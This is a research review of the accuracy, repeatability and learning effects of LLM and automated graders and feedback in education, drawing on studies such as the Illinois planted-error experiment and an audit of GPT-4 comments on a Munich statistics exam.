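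All three researchers work for Medly AI, a commercial vendor, and the answers came from its own mock exams. The table gives results for the best-performing model in each subject, although the differences between models were small. The English figures are based on only eight questions. For science and mathematics, the researchers do not report how many of the errors were in the pupil's favour.

### Differences between questions

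A grader's accuracy can differ greatly between questions, and a figure for the whole exam averages over those differences. Suppose a grader is 95% accurate on nine questions and 50% accurate on the tenth. If every question has the same number of answers, its overall accuracy is 90.5%, even though half its marks on the tenth question are wrong.

On the mathematics exam, how closely a model's marks followed the human marks varied widely between questions. With the lenient prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro's marks had a correlation of 0.82 with the human marks on the fifth question but only 0.08, almost no relation, on the seventh. ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking's marks had a correlation of 0.64 on the seventh question but only 0.12 on the third. The two models had nearly the same average error, so a teacher comparing averages would have seen no reason to prefer either. Correlations from 28 students are imprecise,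 but gaps this large are hard to attribute to chance.

Some kinds of question are consistently harder to grade. AlGhamdi found that grading was clearly less reliable for drawings than for the other questions on three of four measures. In the Linux exam, the models agreed most with the human markers on questions at the first of four levels of cognitive complexity. But Claude Opus 4.5's opposite results on the smoking and anaemia questions showed that difficulty does not explain everything.

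Differences between subjects often reflect how consistently examiners mark as much as how well the software does. The best model for GCSE mathematics agreed with examiners more closely than the best model for science did, but the examiners also agreed with each other more in mathematics, where a question such as "find the highest common factor of 84 and 126" leaves little room for disagreement.

### Questions unlike the examples

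Teachers who reuse a grader on new material can expect it to do worse, though it is hard to predict by how much. The BERT model that was trained on two biology questions and then failed on the third is an extreme case. LLMs can also do worse on new material, because many prompts include a few marked answers for the model to imitate.

Seuti and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *S-GRADES*, tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout on a benchmark that combines 14 collections of marked student work, some of essays and some of short answers. None of these was among the strongest models by the time the results appeared in March 2026. Even with examples from the right collection, the models' agreement with human markers was modest, with an average weighted kappa between 0.34 and 0.43 for short answers, depending on the model, and about 0.42 to 0.43 for essays. Some individual results were complete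 failures. On an engineering collection, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored −0.20, which is worse than chance, with a prompt that relied on five marked examples alone.

In a further test, the five examples came from a different collection. When models graded short English compositions using examples from science answers, their kappa fell by 9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 13% for GPT-4o mini and 17% for Llama 4 Scout. When they graded short answers using examples from essays, it fell by 13% for GPT-4o mini, 47% for Llama 4 Scout and 76% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Swapping examples between two essay collections lowered Llama 4 Scout's kappa by 96% but slightly improved Gemini's.

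The English compositions are letters and short essays by Chinese high-school students, so this was a bigger change than most teachers would make. Moving a prompt from one biology topic to the next would probably reduce accuracy less. Still, a grader's published accuracy on one set of questions is weak evidence of its accuracy on a new set, and the model that did best on the old questions may do worst on the new ones.

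### The same answer marked twice

Repeatability is separate from accuracy, since a grader can make the same mistake every time.

Zhao and Li had each model grade every science answer three times. Two runs gave the same score on 72% of answers for DeepSeek, 41% for Qianwen and 36% for GPT. Most differences were small. Each score was an average over five criteria marked from 0 to 4, so one point on one criterion moved it by 0.2, and GPT's scores differed by 0.24 on average. The intraclass correlation between single runs was at least 0.935 for all three models. That coefficient is high whenever students' scores differ much more from each other than they do between runs, so a student whose answer is close to the pass mark could still pass on one run and fail on another.

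Mühlhoff and Quägwer (2026), in *Automatisierte Korrektur mit KI?*, found larger swings in two commercial tools for German schools. FelloFish comments on students' drafts and rates them on several criteria, and Edaira helps teachers with grading. Both use LLMs, which the paper does not name and the companies can change without notice. The researchers used ten responses, 41 to 280 words long, to a task about lowering the voting age to 14. Nine were written to imitate students' work, and ChatGPT wrote the tenth. In 2025, they submitted each text to each tool ten times with the same criteria.

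For the texts written by people, the gap between the highest and lowest of ten totals for the same text averaged 12 percentage points in FelloFish and 19 in Edaira. The largest gaps were 24 points in FelloFish, on a text that the researchers considered good to very good, and 35 in Edaira. Any two totals for the same text would usually be closer together. On single criteria, FelloFish's ratings of the same text differed by as much as 40 points. An off-topic text about a visit to a swimming pool got 0% from FelloFish every time, while Edaira gave it between 6% and 19%, all for language.

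The researchers also revised some of the texts following each tool's suggestions, and the marks did not reliably rise. With gaps this large, a student whose mark drops after a revision cannot tell whether the text got worse or the grader was inconsistent.

In a further trial, the researchers submitted a text that contained no argument and only described how a good argument should be structured. Edaira gave it 93%, a serious false positive, but FelloFish did not make this error. The researchers ran this test only once.

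Critics, including FelloFish's founder, objected that ten invented texts were too few and that the study had no human comparison. Mühlhoff replies in *Rebuttal zu unseren Studien über KI-Korrektur- und Feedbacktools für den Schulunterricht* (2026) that the tests prove such errors exist but cannot show how common they are in classrooms. He also calculated an intraclass correlation of 0.718 for a third tool, Fobizz, which he had tested earlier. He gives this figure little weight because his texts ranged from very good to nearly empty, so their order could stay fairly stable while individual marks moved a lot. Both sides have a point, because the study can't show how often a student would get a badly wrong mark, and a stable ranking would not help a student who got one.

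Settings make a large difference to how consistently an LLM marks the same work. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment* (2026), a Cambridge-led study of undergraduate essays, had three LLMs re-mark 100 essays over five days at a temperature of 0, the least random setting. Gemini 3 Flash gave identical marks 99% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 98% and GPT-5.4 84%. AlGhamdi had 15 exam papers marked again a week later, and the two sets of marks had an intraclass correlation of 0.96. He also cites a test by Xue, Xiao and colleagues (2026) in which raising the temperature from 0 to 1 reduced agreement between repeated runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 0.985 to 0.750, measured by a version of kappa. In that test, consistent models were no more accurate than inconsistent ones.

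### Essays as a contrast

The models in the OpRaise study were consistent but often wrong. They marked 761 pieces of assessed psychology work that human markers at three universities had already graded. The three models' combined mark fell in the same degree class as the human mark for 63% of the work at Cambridge, 53% at Nottingham and 35% at Manchester Metropolitan. The project's full paper, *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026), describes how the models pulled marks towards the middle. When two essays were 10 points apart in the human marks, the models put them only 2.5 to 3 points apart on average. Work that had earned less than 50 got nearly 12 points too many, and first-class work got about 12 too few. Some of this is unavoidable, since an exceptional human mark may itself be a little too high or too low. But the models'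 marks were much less spread out than the human ones at every university, and telling the models to avoid the middle did not help.

Researchers at Cardiff University and the University of Melbourne found the same narrow spread in marks for 50 bioscience essays. In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, they had two versions of ChatGPT mark each essay on seven criteria with four prompts. The overall marks were often broadly similar to the human ones, but marks for individual essays and criteria could be far off. ChatGPT was generally more generous than the human markers, whereas the OpRaise models were harsher on average, so a correction that suits one course could make marks worse in another. Cardiff University's August 2026 announcement of the findings, *GenAI cannot accurately mark essays in Higher Education*, concludes that such tools cannot replace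 human markers. A short-answer grader that only marks answers right or wrong can't drift towards the middle, but it has the equivalent problem of having to mark partly right answers as one or the other.

### Graders compared with human markers

Human markers agree less than many students would expect. Corsi and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Dracup in which the correlation between first and second markers of UK psychology degree work ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 across compulsory units. GPT-5.4's rank correlation of 0.67 with the Cambridge marks falls within that range, but the best model at Manchester Metropolitan, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.43, which is below it. On short answers, GCSE examiners had a kappa of 0.69 in science, well below the 0.83 that two markers reached on the Illinois programming exam, so the same grader could compare well with human markers in one setting and poorly in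 the other.

The software does best where the mark scheme is explicit and the answer is clearly right or clearly wrong. On the GCSE papers and the programming exams, the best models' marks were about as close to the examiners' marks as a second examiner's would have been. GPT-5.2 likewise did well on the best and worst biology answers. The software is also fast and cheap. Claude Opus 4.6 marked 60 handwritten exam papers in about 45 minutes, and Fox and colleagues put the cost of marking 1,000 student papers at $1 to $120, depending on the model.

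People are better than automated graders at judging partly right answers, drawings and badly photographed handwriting, and at noticing when a student has answered a different question. AlGhamdi describes a test by Flodén (2025) in which ChatGPT 3.5 accepted answers to a related question that the teachers would not have accepted. That model is old, but Edaira's 93% for a text with no argument is a similar mistake.

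LLMs from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes, whereas human markers' mistakes vary more, which is why a second marker is useful. In Zhao and Li's test, GPT, DeepSeek and Qianwen were all wrong on the same 89 answers, more than half of each model's errors. In the essay study, all three models' marks differed from the human mark in the same direction on 63% of the work, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. The models agreed with each other most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed with the human markers least. A student who checks a doubtful mark by asking another chatbot may therefore get the same wrong answer again.

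## What a wrong mark does to learning

A student who accepts a "right" mark on a wrong answer may repeat the mistake when the topic comes up again. In the Illinois programming course, Li and colleagues found that students whose wrong answers were marked right did worse on similar questions later in the session than students whose wrong answers were marked wrong. Right answers marked wrong also led to worse results, but only among students who worked without an interviewer. Other researchers have found the same asymmetry in how students react to the two errors. The evidence for lasting harm is weaker, and in one recent experiment learners gained even from LLM feedback that always contained errors.

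### Planting errors in a practice session

The Illinois grader for Explain in Plain English questions was about 87% accurate, so a student answering a handful of questions might never be misgraded. The researchers also could not order students to write wrong answers, so they fixed some marks in advance. Two practice questions always came back "right" and two always came back "wrong", whatever the student wrote, and the grader marked the rest as usual. This produced a false positive when a student answered an always-right question incorrectly, and a false negative when a student answered an always-wrong question correctly. Students saw the same kind of example answers as on their homework, and learned about the fixed marks only at the end, when the researchers corrected them.

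Thirty-six students completed the experiment as an online survey and 29 as a Zoom interview, after the researchers excluded five for reasons such as failing attention checks. The survey had six practice questions and typically took 23 minutes. The interview had eight and took about 80 minutes, because the interviewer asked after each question whether students thought their answer was correct and what they had done with the feedback. Survey students could click a button if they thought the grader had made a mistake, but nobody asked them to explain anything, so the survey was closer to ordinary homework.

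Students then took a post-test with an altered version of each of the eight practice questions. In seven, a course instructor had reversed the operators, so that "less than" became "greater than" or adding became subtracting. In the eighth, a test for even numbers became a test for odd ones. A student who had only memorised the example answer would get the altered question wrong. Students earned 25 cents for each right answer and got no feedback on the post-test.

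Li and colleagues compared false positives with true negatives, because the answer is wrong in both cases and only the mark differs. For the same reason, they compared false negatives with true positives, where the answer is right in both cases. Comparing all students who received a mistaken mark with all who did not would be misleading, because students who write wrong answers may be weaker or may have had harder questions. A statistical model adjusted for differences between students and between questions, question order and students' confidence. The table shows its estimates of the chance of a right answer on the post-test.

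| Practice answer and mark | Survey | Interview |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, marked wrong | 37.2% | 40.3% |
| Wrong answer, marked right | 16.3% | 28.8% |
| Right answer, marked right | 67.0% | 67.1% |
| Right answer, marked wrong | 36.3% | 61.7% |

### Wrong answers marked right

A false positive more than halved the chance of a right post-test answer in the survey and cut it by more than a quarter in the interviews. Of the wrong post-test answers that followed a false positive, 60% repeated the original mistake or contained more errors, and another 26% corrected only part of it. A student who got credit for saying that code "adds up the even numbers" when it counts them might, for example, repeat the mistake by saying that code counting the odd numbers adds them up. The remaining 14% would have been right for the practice question, so those students may have memorised an example answer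 or not noticed that the code had changed.

Li and colleagues found that students spent less time on the feedback when a wrong answer was marked right than when it was marked wrong, by about a third in the survey and a fifth in the interviews. Many interviewees said they also skipped or skimmed the example answers on their homework after being told they were right. One student read the examples during the interview, found a mistake, and said that without them the reaction would have been "Okay, sweet, I'm right."

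Students who spent less time on the feedback were less likely to notice that their answer was wrong. Survey students recognised their mistake an estimated 75% of the time when the grader correctly marked the answer wrong, and 20% of the time when it mistakenly marked the answer right. In the interviews, the figures were 73% and 37%.

After a false positive, students who noticed their mistake had higher odds of a right post-test answer than those who did not, by a factor of about 2.7 in the interviews and 3.5 in the survey. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so tripling them raises a 20% chance to about 43%. Spending more time on the feedback made no measurable difference unless it led the student to notice the mistake.

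The time students spent on the feedback only partly explains why they failed to notice that their answers were wrong. Among students who spent equally long on it, those with a mistaken "right" were still much less likely to say that their answer was wrong. Some interviewees read the example answers and called their own answer "similar", although it described the code incorrectly. Others had the right idea but put it too vaguely for the course's standard, and insisted that the meaning was the same. Li and colleagues interpret this as a bias against admitting a mistake after a positive mark, and suggest that more detailed comments on "right" answers might counter it. A simpler possible explanation is that a student who half understands the code may not see how the example differs and may reasonably trust the grader.

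After a false positive (a wrong answer marked correct), students who realised their answer was wrong did about as well on the post-test as students who recognised a mistake that the grader had marked wrong. Students who still believed their wrong answer did worse if the grader had marked it correct than if it had marked it wrong.

The survey's figures for noticing are less reliable than the interviews' because students who did not click the button were counted as agreeing with the grader. A student who clicked through without reading would therefore count as having recognised a mistake in their answer when it was correctly marked wrong, and as having missed one when it was wrongly marked right. Survey students used the button for only 2 of the 52 false positives, but 17 of the 36 students later said that they had not reported every error they noticed. The survey's estimate of how often students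 noticed errors excludes those 17. The interviewers asked students directly and found a smaller gap in the same direction.

### Right answers marked wrong

Students in the survey were much less likely to answer the post-test question correctly if the grader had marked their correct answer wrong. Among interviewees, the drop from 67.1% to 61.7% was too small to distinguish from no change.

In the survey, students spent more than twice as long on the feedback after a false negative as after a true positive, and about as long as when their answer really was wrong. Many concluded that their right answer was wrong. Noticing the grading error made no measurable difference to their post-test results, unlike with false positives.

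The false negatives mostly harmed how students worded their answers. Of the 23 wrong post-test answers that followed false negatives, 22 still showed that the student understood the code. One interviewee compared a rejected answer with the examples and decided that the phrase "from list x" was unnecessary. The course required that kind of detail about the input, and the student got the post-test question wrong by leaving it out.

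Neither the time students spent on the feedback nor whether they noticed the wrong mark explains why learning suffered in the survey but not in the interviews. Li and colleagues suggest that talking protected the interviewees, who had to say how they had used the feedback and why they thought their answer was right or wrong. Explaining one's reasoning is known to help learning. The interviews may have reduced the harm from false positives in the same way. Interviewees spent a median of 26 seconds on the feedback after a false positive, compared with 7 seconds in the survey.

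This explanation is plausible but untested. The researchers did not assign students to the survey or the interview at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The survey's result for false negatives also rests on only 19 cases. The later answer was right in six of them, and a few more right answers would have made the drop look much smaller.

### Comparing the two errors

In the survey, a false positive lowered the chance of a right post-test answer by 21 percentage points and a false negative by 31. In the invented class of 1,000 answers, the grader made 60 errors of each kind. At the survey's rates, the false positives would lead to about 13 fewer right answers on the next question and the false negatives to about 18 fewer. At the interviews' rates, the false positives would lead to about 7 fewer and the false negatives to about 3 fewer.

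Li and colleagues nevertheless advise teachers to reduce false positives first when the aim is for students to master the material, which affects where a teacher should set the pass threshold. They reason that a student who rewords a correct description too vaguely after a false negative still knows what the code does, but a false positive can leave a student with a wrong understanding of it. False negatives also send students back to the feedback, which teachers want them to read. After a false positive, a student has to look for a mistake in an answer that was marked correct.

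That argument is strongest for a course like the one in Illinois, where a right answer could fail for being too vague or too detailed. The post-test used the same strict standard, so a student who lost marks for wording was counted as not having learned. A more lenient post-test would probably have shown less harm from false negatives and about the same harm from false positives.

### Stronger and weaker students

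About two-thirds of the participants expected an A in the course. In the survey, a false positive cut these students' chance of answering a post-test question correctly by 26 percentage points, from 45% to 19%. For students who expected a B or C, it cut their chance by 13 points, from 24% to 11%. Li and colleagues had expected the weaker students to be harmed more.

The difference arises partly because both groups lost slightly more than half of their chance, and the stronger students started with more. The stronger students were also worse at noticing false positives, catching an estimated 18% of them in the survey compared with 28% for the others. Li and colleagues suspect that they were more confident in their answers and so more likely to believe a mark of "right". The interviews showed no clear difference in harm between the groups.

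Stronger students benefited more than weaker ones when they noticed an error, probably because they could learn from the example answers. One interviewee with a poor grasp of Python got every question wrong, both in practice and on the post-test. The student admitted not knowing enough to judge the grader and accepted its marks by default. Finding out that a mark was wrong would not have been enough for this student to learn from it, because the example answers made little sense to them either.

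### What the Illinois experiment leaves open

All 65 participants came from one course. They took the post-test in the same sitting, so it shows whether they had corrected a mistake soon afterwards, not what they knew at the final exam. The researchers recorded the time between the feedback appearing and the click on "Next", which is a poor measure of how carefully students read. Careful students may also read for longer and notice more, whatever mark they get. The researchers adjusted for some student traits, such as how much students valued the questions, but could not adjust for those they had not measured.

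The planted errors also differ from those of a real grader. A real grader usually passes wrong answers that resemble right ones, whereas the experiment's preset "right" could be given to any wrong answer, even one the student would easily recognise as wrong. Students may therefore miss even more false positives on their homework than they did in the experiment. The experiment also marked more than a third of wrong answers "right", about three times the rate on the Illinois exam, and seeing so many errors could have made some students more suspicious than usual.

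### Missing ideas in science essays

Younger students writing longer texts respond to the two errors in much the same way. Dey, Gnesdilow and colleagues studied eighth-graders (aged about 13 or 14) at public schools in the American Midwest in *Potential Pitfalls of False Positives*. The students ran experiments in a roller coaster simulation and wrote an essay explaining how height, mass and energy are related. A program called PyrEval searched each sentence for six key ideas and returned a chart with a green tick beside each idea it found and an orange question mark beside each one it did not find. The students then revised their essays.

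The chart also had a column headed "My Confidence", which gave the program's estimate of how accurate it was about each idea. The students knew the feedback might be wrong and were told to consider this column when deciding what to revise.

The researchers checked the first and revised essays of 60 students, chosen at random from those who had handed in both. Across 60 essays with six ideas each, PyrEval got 91 of 360 judgements wrong, or about a quarter. It gave credit for 67 ideas that were missing and failed to detect 24 that were there.

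| PyrEval's error | Cases | Students who revised that idea |
|---|---|---|
| Ticked a missing idea (false positive) | 67 | 15 (22%) |
| Missed an idea that was there (false negative) | 24 | 22 (92%) |

In both rows, most students followed the chart, and they did so more often when its question mark was wrong than when it was right. The totals imply that they revised about 58 of the 81 ideas that really were missing, or 72%. Restating an idea already in the essay is probably easier than adding one that was overlooked. A student who reworked an existing idea was doing what the mistaken feedback said, so these figures do not mean that students were good at spotting false negatives.

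Neither the general warning nor the confidence column led most students to the ideas that were missing despite a green tick. Every student had the column, so the study cannot show whether it helped a little. Some of the 15 revisions may also have been luck, since a student can add a missing idea while improving a passage for other reasons.

Dey and colleagues then looked for an effect on learning, using an 11-point multiple-choice test that the class took before and after the unit. Of the 60 students, 43 had received at least one false positive, and 34 of those had taken both tests. Students who left more of their false positives uncorrected tended to score slightly lower on the second test, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. With 34 students, only a large effect would have shown up. The test also covered material from other activities, and it used the same questions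 both times. The study is good evidence that students leave false positives uncorrected, but it neither confirms nor refutes the harm that Li and colleagues found.

### Programs that students could test for themselves

The effect of a wrong mark also depends on whether the student has another way to tell if the work is correct. In *A Multicriteria Evaluation for Data-Driven Programming Feedback Systems* (Shabrina, Marwan and colleagues, 2022), 27 students who were not majoring in computer science wrote a program to draw a square spiral. The software listed four objectives on the screen, such as using a loop with the correct number of turns, and marked each one green when it detected that the student had met it. It looked for features common to earlier students' correct programs, so it sometimes misjudged unusual solutions.

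The researchers replayed every edit. The software wrongly marked 14 objectives as complete, and in 11 of those cases they saw some harm, such as a student handing in a flawed program. The software never recognised another 12 objectives that students had completed. Only 3 of those cases caused harm, which was wasted time. One student had a correct program after 2 minutes and 24 seconds but spent another 12 minutes changing it because the last objective did not turn green.

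Six students had written the wrong numbers of turns into their loops, but their programs happened to draw a proper spiral. The loop objective turned green, and they handed in the work without correcting it. Three others saw all four objectives turn green while their programs still failed to draw a spiral, but they all kept working until their programs were correct.

Students could check the mark against a drawing on the screen, which did not come from the grader. A student who explains code in a sentence can check the mark only against the example answers, and has to read them carefully to benefit. Shabrina and colleagues had no comparison group and gave no test afterwards, so they describe harm to the students' work and time, not to their learning.

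### Deliberately wrong feedback in the laboratory

Psychologists can control errors more closely when the task is simple. Hirst (2013) taught 64 undergraduates invented names for five invented shapes. The study, *An Examination of the Effects of Feedback Accuracy on Academic Task Acquisition*, was a master's thesis that became a journal article with Florence DiGennaro Reed in 2015. On each of 500 trials, a computer showed a shape and five possible names, then displayed "Correct" or "Incorrect". For the first 160 to 300 trials, the feedback was accurate 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time, depending on the group. After that it was always accurate. Hirst counted a student as having learned the names after 15 right choices in a row.

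| Accuracy of early feedback | Learned during inaccurate feedback | Learned after it became accurate | Never learned | Average trials needed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 of 16 | 14 | 2 | 136 |
| 50% | 0 of 16 | 12 | 4 | 102 |
| 75% | 4 of 16 | 10 | 2 | 54 |

Students who received mostly wrong feedback recovered slowly once it became reliable. Hirst suggests that they had formed rules about which name went with which shape and kept following them. The group with 75% accurate feedback did not differ significantly from the group whose feedback was always right, although two students in the 75% group never learned the names.

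Young children were less tolerant of errors in feedback. In a second experiment, Hirst taught four preschoolers to pick out a country in Asia, a river in Europe, an aquatic insect and a moon of Jupiter. Each child got accurate feedback on one task and inaccurate feedback on the other three. At first, all four learned only the task with accurate feedback. Even when feedback on the other tasks was 75% accurate, the children did not learn them until the errors stopped. Some children repeatedly chose a wrong answer that had earned them praise and a token, much as a student may repeat a wrong answer that was marked correct.

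Li and colleagues cite two similar laboratory studies. Brand and colleagues (2020) found that inaccurate feedback made people more likely to fail to learn a simple matching task, whether the feedback came from a person or a computer. Johnson and colleagues (2015) found that accurate feedback improved performance more than feedback unrelated to how people had done.

These experiments show that wrong feedback can prevent learning, but their percentages do not apply to a grader that is 87% accurate. The participants could learn only from the feedback, whereas the Illinois students also had example answers. Hirst's errors also came at random, so the same choice could be "Correct" on one trial and "Incorrect" on the next, and one of the children commented on the contradiction. The Illinois grader always gives the same answer the same mark, so its students had no such clue. Because Hirst mixed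 both kinds of error, his results do not show which did more harm.

### Experiments with LLM feedback

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2023 Illinois experiment with an LLM as the grader. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (Vu, Shi and Hsu, 2026) also used Explain in Plain English questions, with 27 students, but it tested whether students respond differently to a tutor they believe is human. The same person tutored them whether or not the tutor was labelled human. For the effects of inaccurate marks, the paper still cited the Illinois experiment, which Hsu had co-led. The closest recent evidence on errors comes from experiments with false explanations rather than false marks.

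One of them, *When LLMs Hallucinate* (Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025), randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups, each working on 12 mathematics problems. One group got accurate feedback written by an LLM, one got feedback with errors in half of the messages, one got feedback with errors in every message, and one got no feedback. The learners answered the same questions before and after, and both the group with accurate feedback and the group with errors in every message improved significantly more than the group with no feedback.

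Learners whose feedback always contained errors were more confused and spent more time on the problems than those with no feedback. The more errors the feedback contained, the less accurate learners rated it. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that learners noticed the errors and thought harder. If so, the experiment fits the Illinois findings better than it first appears to, because false positives did harm when students failed to notice them. The group with errors in half of its messages did not improve significantly. Occasional errors may be harder to spot than constant ones, though the experiment did not test that explanation. Feedback from a grader that is right most of the time is more like the feedback this group received.

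In another experiment, most learners missed a chatbot's errors. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make particular factual mistakes. According to a university press release, Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), the 177 participants could check answers in an online textbook and search engines and received a small payment for reporting errors, but had only about a 15% chance of reporting one. Those who met errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those who did not. A follow-up by Li, Song and colleagues (2026), *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, attributes such failures to too much trust, mental overload and a focus on short-term gains.

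The low scores on practice problems show immediate harm, because the chatbot had just given learners false information about the topic. They do not show how much of that information learners still believed a week later. Undetected errors also lowered learners' confidence in their ability.

The chatbot's errors harmed learning more among participants who knew less statistics beforehand, whereas in the Illinois survey the stronger students lost more. The type of error may explain the difference. The chatbot supplied false facts that beginners could not check, while the Illinois grader approved wrong answers that students had already written, and confident students had the least reason to question that approval.

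## Mistakes in the written feedback

A written comment gives more information than a right-or-wrong mark: what the student wrote, what the facts are, why the answer earned its mark and what the student should do next. Any of these can be false or useless even when the mark is correct. On a statistics mock exam in Munich, about 7% of an LLM's comments contained a mistake, and most of the faulty comments went to students whose answers were wrong. Two experiments on how such mistakes affect learning, one with mathematics feedback and one with a statistics chatbot, seem to conflict.

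### Five ways a comment can fail

Suppose students have to describe code that counts the even numbers in a list. These invented comments go wrong in different ways:

- A right mark with a false reason. The student writes "it adds up the even numbers", and the grader correctly marks this wrong. The comment is "No, the code only uses the odd numbers." The student now has two misunderstandings instead of one.
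- An invented error. The student writes "it counts how many even numbers are in the list" and gets the credit, with the comment "Be careful not to confuse counting with adding." Nothing in the answer suggests that confusion.
- A missed error. The student writes "it counts the evan numbers and then deletes them". The grader correctly marks this wrong, but the comment is only "Check your spelling of 'even'." The student goes on believing that the code deletes something.
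- A comment that contradicts the mark. The student writes "it tells you how many values are even". The mark is "wrong" and the comment is "Yes, this is exactly what the code does."
- True but useless advice. The student writes "it prints the list backwards" and gets the comment "Read the code again and think about what it does."

Comments can contradict the marks they accompany. On the programming exams that Habibullah and colleagues studied, some students got zero along with a list of the points they had earned. One way to prevent this is to settle the mark first and have the LLM only explain it. Aggarwal, Sil and colleagues (2024) did this for about 5,800 exam answers from engineering courses in *I understand why I got this grade*. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the question, the reference answer, the student's answer and the teacher's verdict, and asked it to explain the verdict. Three master's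 students rated 300 of the explanations for correctness, giving an average of 4.55 out of 5.

An average rating does not show how many comments were wrong. The method also depends on a correct verdict. If the grader marks a wrong answer right, an LLM told to justify that verdict will probably give the student a persuasive reason to believe it.

*Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025) sorts false comments by what they conflict with: the student's answer or the assignment, another part of the same comment, or the facts of the subject. Students can catch an invented error by rereading their answer, and a careful reader can notice a comment that contradicts itself. False statements about the subject are harder to catch because students need the knowledge that the course is supposed to teach them.

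### A statistics mock exam in Munich

In January 2024, 70 students in an introductory statistics course at LMU Munich took an old exam as practice. An online platform sent each answer to GPT-4 with the question, the teacher's solution and the marking guidelines, and students could then read GPT-4's comments. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, checked all 2,389 comments and flagged 167 (7%) that might mislead or confuse a beginner.

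Of the faulty comments, 137 were on wrong answers and 30 on right ones. About half of the answers were wrong, so about 11% of the comments on wrong answers were faulty, compared with less than 3% on right answers. The difference is unsurprising, because commenting on a wrong answer requires finding and explaining the mistake, while a right answer may need little more than "well done". The average student received 34 comments, two or three of them faulty.

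Two of the 38 tasks accounted for 64 of the 167 faulty comments. One task asked for two quartiles, the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the data. The exam had introduced a new table one task earlier, but 34 comments used figures from an older one. In one comment, GPT-4 told a student that the calculation was basically correct but "you apparently used the wrong table".

The other task asked students to predict a household's holiday spending from a formula. One variable was 1 if the household had any children and 0 if it had none, but in 30 comments GPT-4 treated it as the number of children. In one of them, it entered an income of 2,700 and "children = 2" into the formula and gave the result as 945.36 euros. Those values give 878.64, while entering 1 for children, as the teacher intended, gives 945.36. GPT-4 had probably taken the right result from the teacher's solution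 and attached false working to it, so a student who compared only the final figures would not have noticed the mistake.

Other errors came from the way GPT-4 used the teacher's solution. Ten comments treated 0.3021 euros and 30 cents as different answers. Fourteen gave one valid formula for chi-squared, a measure of how strongly two categories are related, but explained the steps of another. Eight did not clearly distinguish ordinal data, which have a natural order, from nominal data, which have none. A few comments included invented details, such as birds and fish in a question about cat and dog owners.

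Herklotz and colleagues divide these errors by how easily a student would notice them. Most students will realise that 30 cents is about 0.30 euros, and the comment will only annoy them, though an insecure student might start to doubt a right answer. A fluent explanation that misdescribes ordinal data can "silently" give a student a wrong idea. The researchers did not test which errors students noticed, so this division is their own judgement. In a survey at the end of the course, 93% of those who had used the platform rated the comments as rather or very useful, but students who had missed an error would have had no reason to rate the comments lower.

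The 7% includes trivial faults, such as a single mistranslated word, because the researchers defined errors broadly. But one person read all the comments and a second checked only those the first had flagged, so the count leaves out any errors the first reader missed. The platform used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, which is far behind current models.

### Error rates in other systems

Better models still make more mistakes on wrong answers than on right ones. AlGhamdi also checked the comments that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote on 20 handwritten computer graphics papers. Where students had lost marks, 7.2% of the comments were inaccurate, and where they had full marks, 2.2% were, compared with 11% and 3% in Munich. The two studies defined errors differently, and AlGhamdi judged the comments alone, so the lower rates are weak evidence of progress. Some of the recurring errors came from misreading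 the page. When a student had changed a multiple-choice answer, the model could be unsure which option counted, and on drawings it sometimes looked at the wrong area. It also accepted keywords without checking whether the student understood the concept.

Some systems make far fewer factual errors. In a trial described in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors in the UK reviewed messages that Google's LearnLM drafted for pupils. They found factual errors in only 5 of 3,617 drafts, or 0.1%. One draft asked a pupil how they had found that the highest common factor of 6 and 9 was 2, and the tutor changed the 2 to a 3. Many such messages are questions, which contain few factual claims, but a comment explaining why an answer lost a mark has to include some.

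Longer exchanges give an LLM more chances to make a mistake. In *Beyond Final Answers*, Gupta, Reddig and colleagues (2025) judged that 90% of LLM tutoring conversations in mathematics gave students good support, but only 56.6% were entirely correct. Even a low error rate per message can produce such a figure. If each message independently had a 5% chance of containing an error, only about 60% of ten-message conversations would be free of errors.

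Students' complaints show which mistakes they can notice. In *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance* (2026), students could mark each comment "Good" or "Poor", though few did. Of the comments marked "Poor", the researchers found 12 that criticised code written in the same way as the course's examples, 7 that found no problem although the program was failing its tests, and 4 that named the wrong problem and missed the real one. In 3 cases the comment was correct and the student had used it to fix the program. These students could check the comments against test results and course examples, which a student explaining a biological process in two sentences does not have.

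### Comments that are true but do not help

A comment can be free of false statements and still not address the student's misunderstanding. Zhao, Jiao and Xu (2026), in *Beyond Score Accuracy*, compared comments by a teacher and three LLMs on 3,041 answers to computer science questions at a Spanish university. The models were DeepSeek-V3.2 and small, cheap versions of Qwen and Gemini. A program searched each comment for typical wording, such as "incorrect" for a misconception or "should" for a suggestion. In the table, the weakest answers are those the teacher gave 0 to 2 marks out of 10.

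| Comments containing | Teacher, all answers | LLMs, all answers | Teacher, weakest answers | LLMs, weakest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 64% | 78–87% | 23% | 47–57% |
| A misconception | 15% | 5–7% | 32% | 5–7% |
| A suggestion for improvement | 16% | 75–92% | 3% | 60–77% |

The teacher pointed out misconceptions about twice as often on the weakest answers as overall. The LLMs showed no such increase, although the weakest answers presumably contained the most misunderstandings. The LLMs' comments mostly listed what was missing and suggested adding it. A student who thinks that some code adds numbers might read "you should also mention counting", add the word and keep the mistaken idea. The LLMs' tone also stayed positive on the weakest answers, while the teacher's became slightly negative, so students who judge how badly they did by tone would get little warning from the LLMs.

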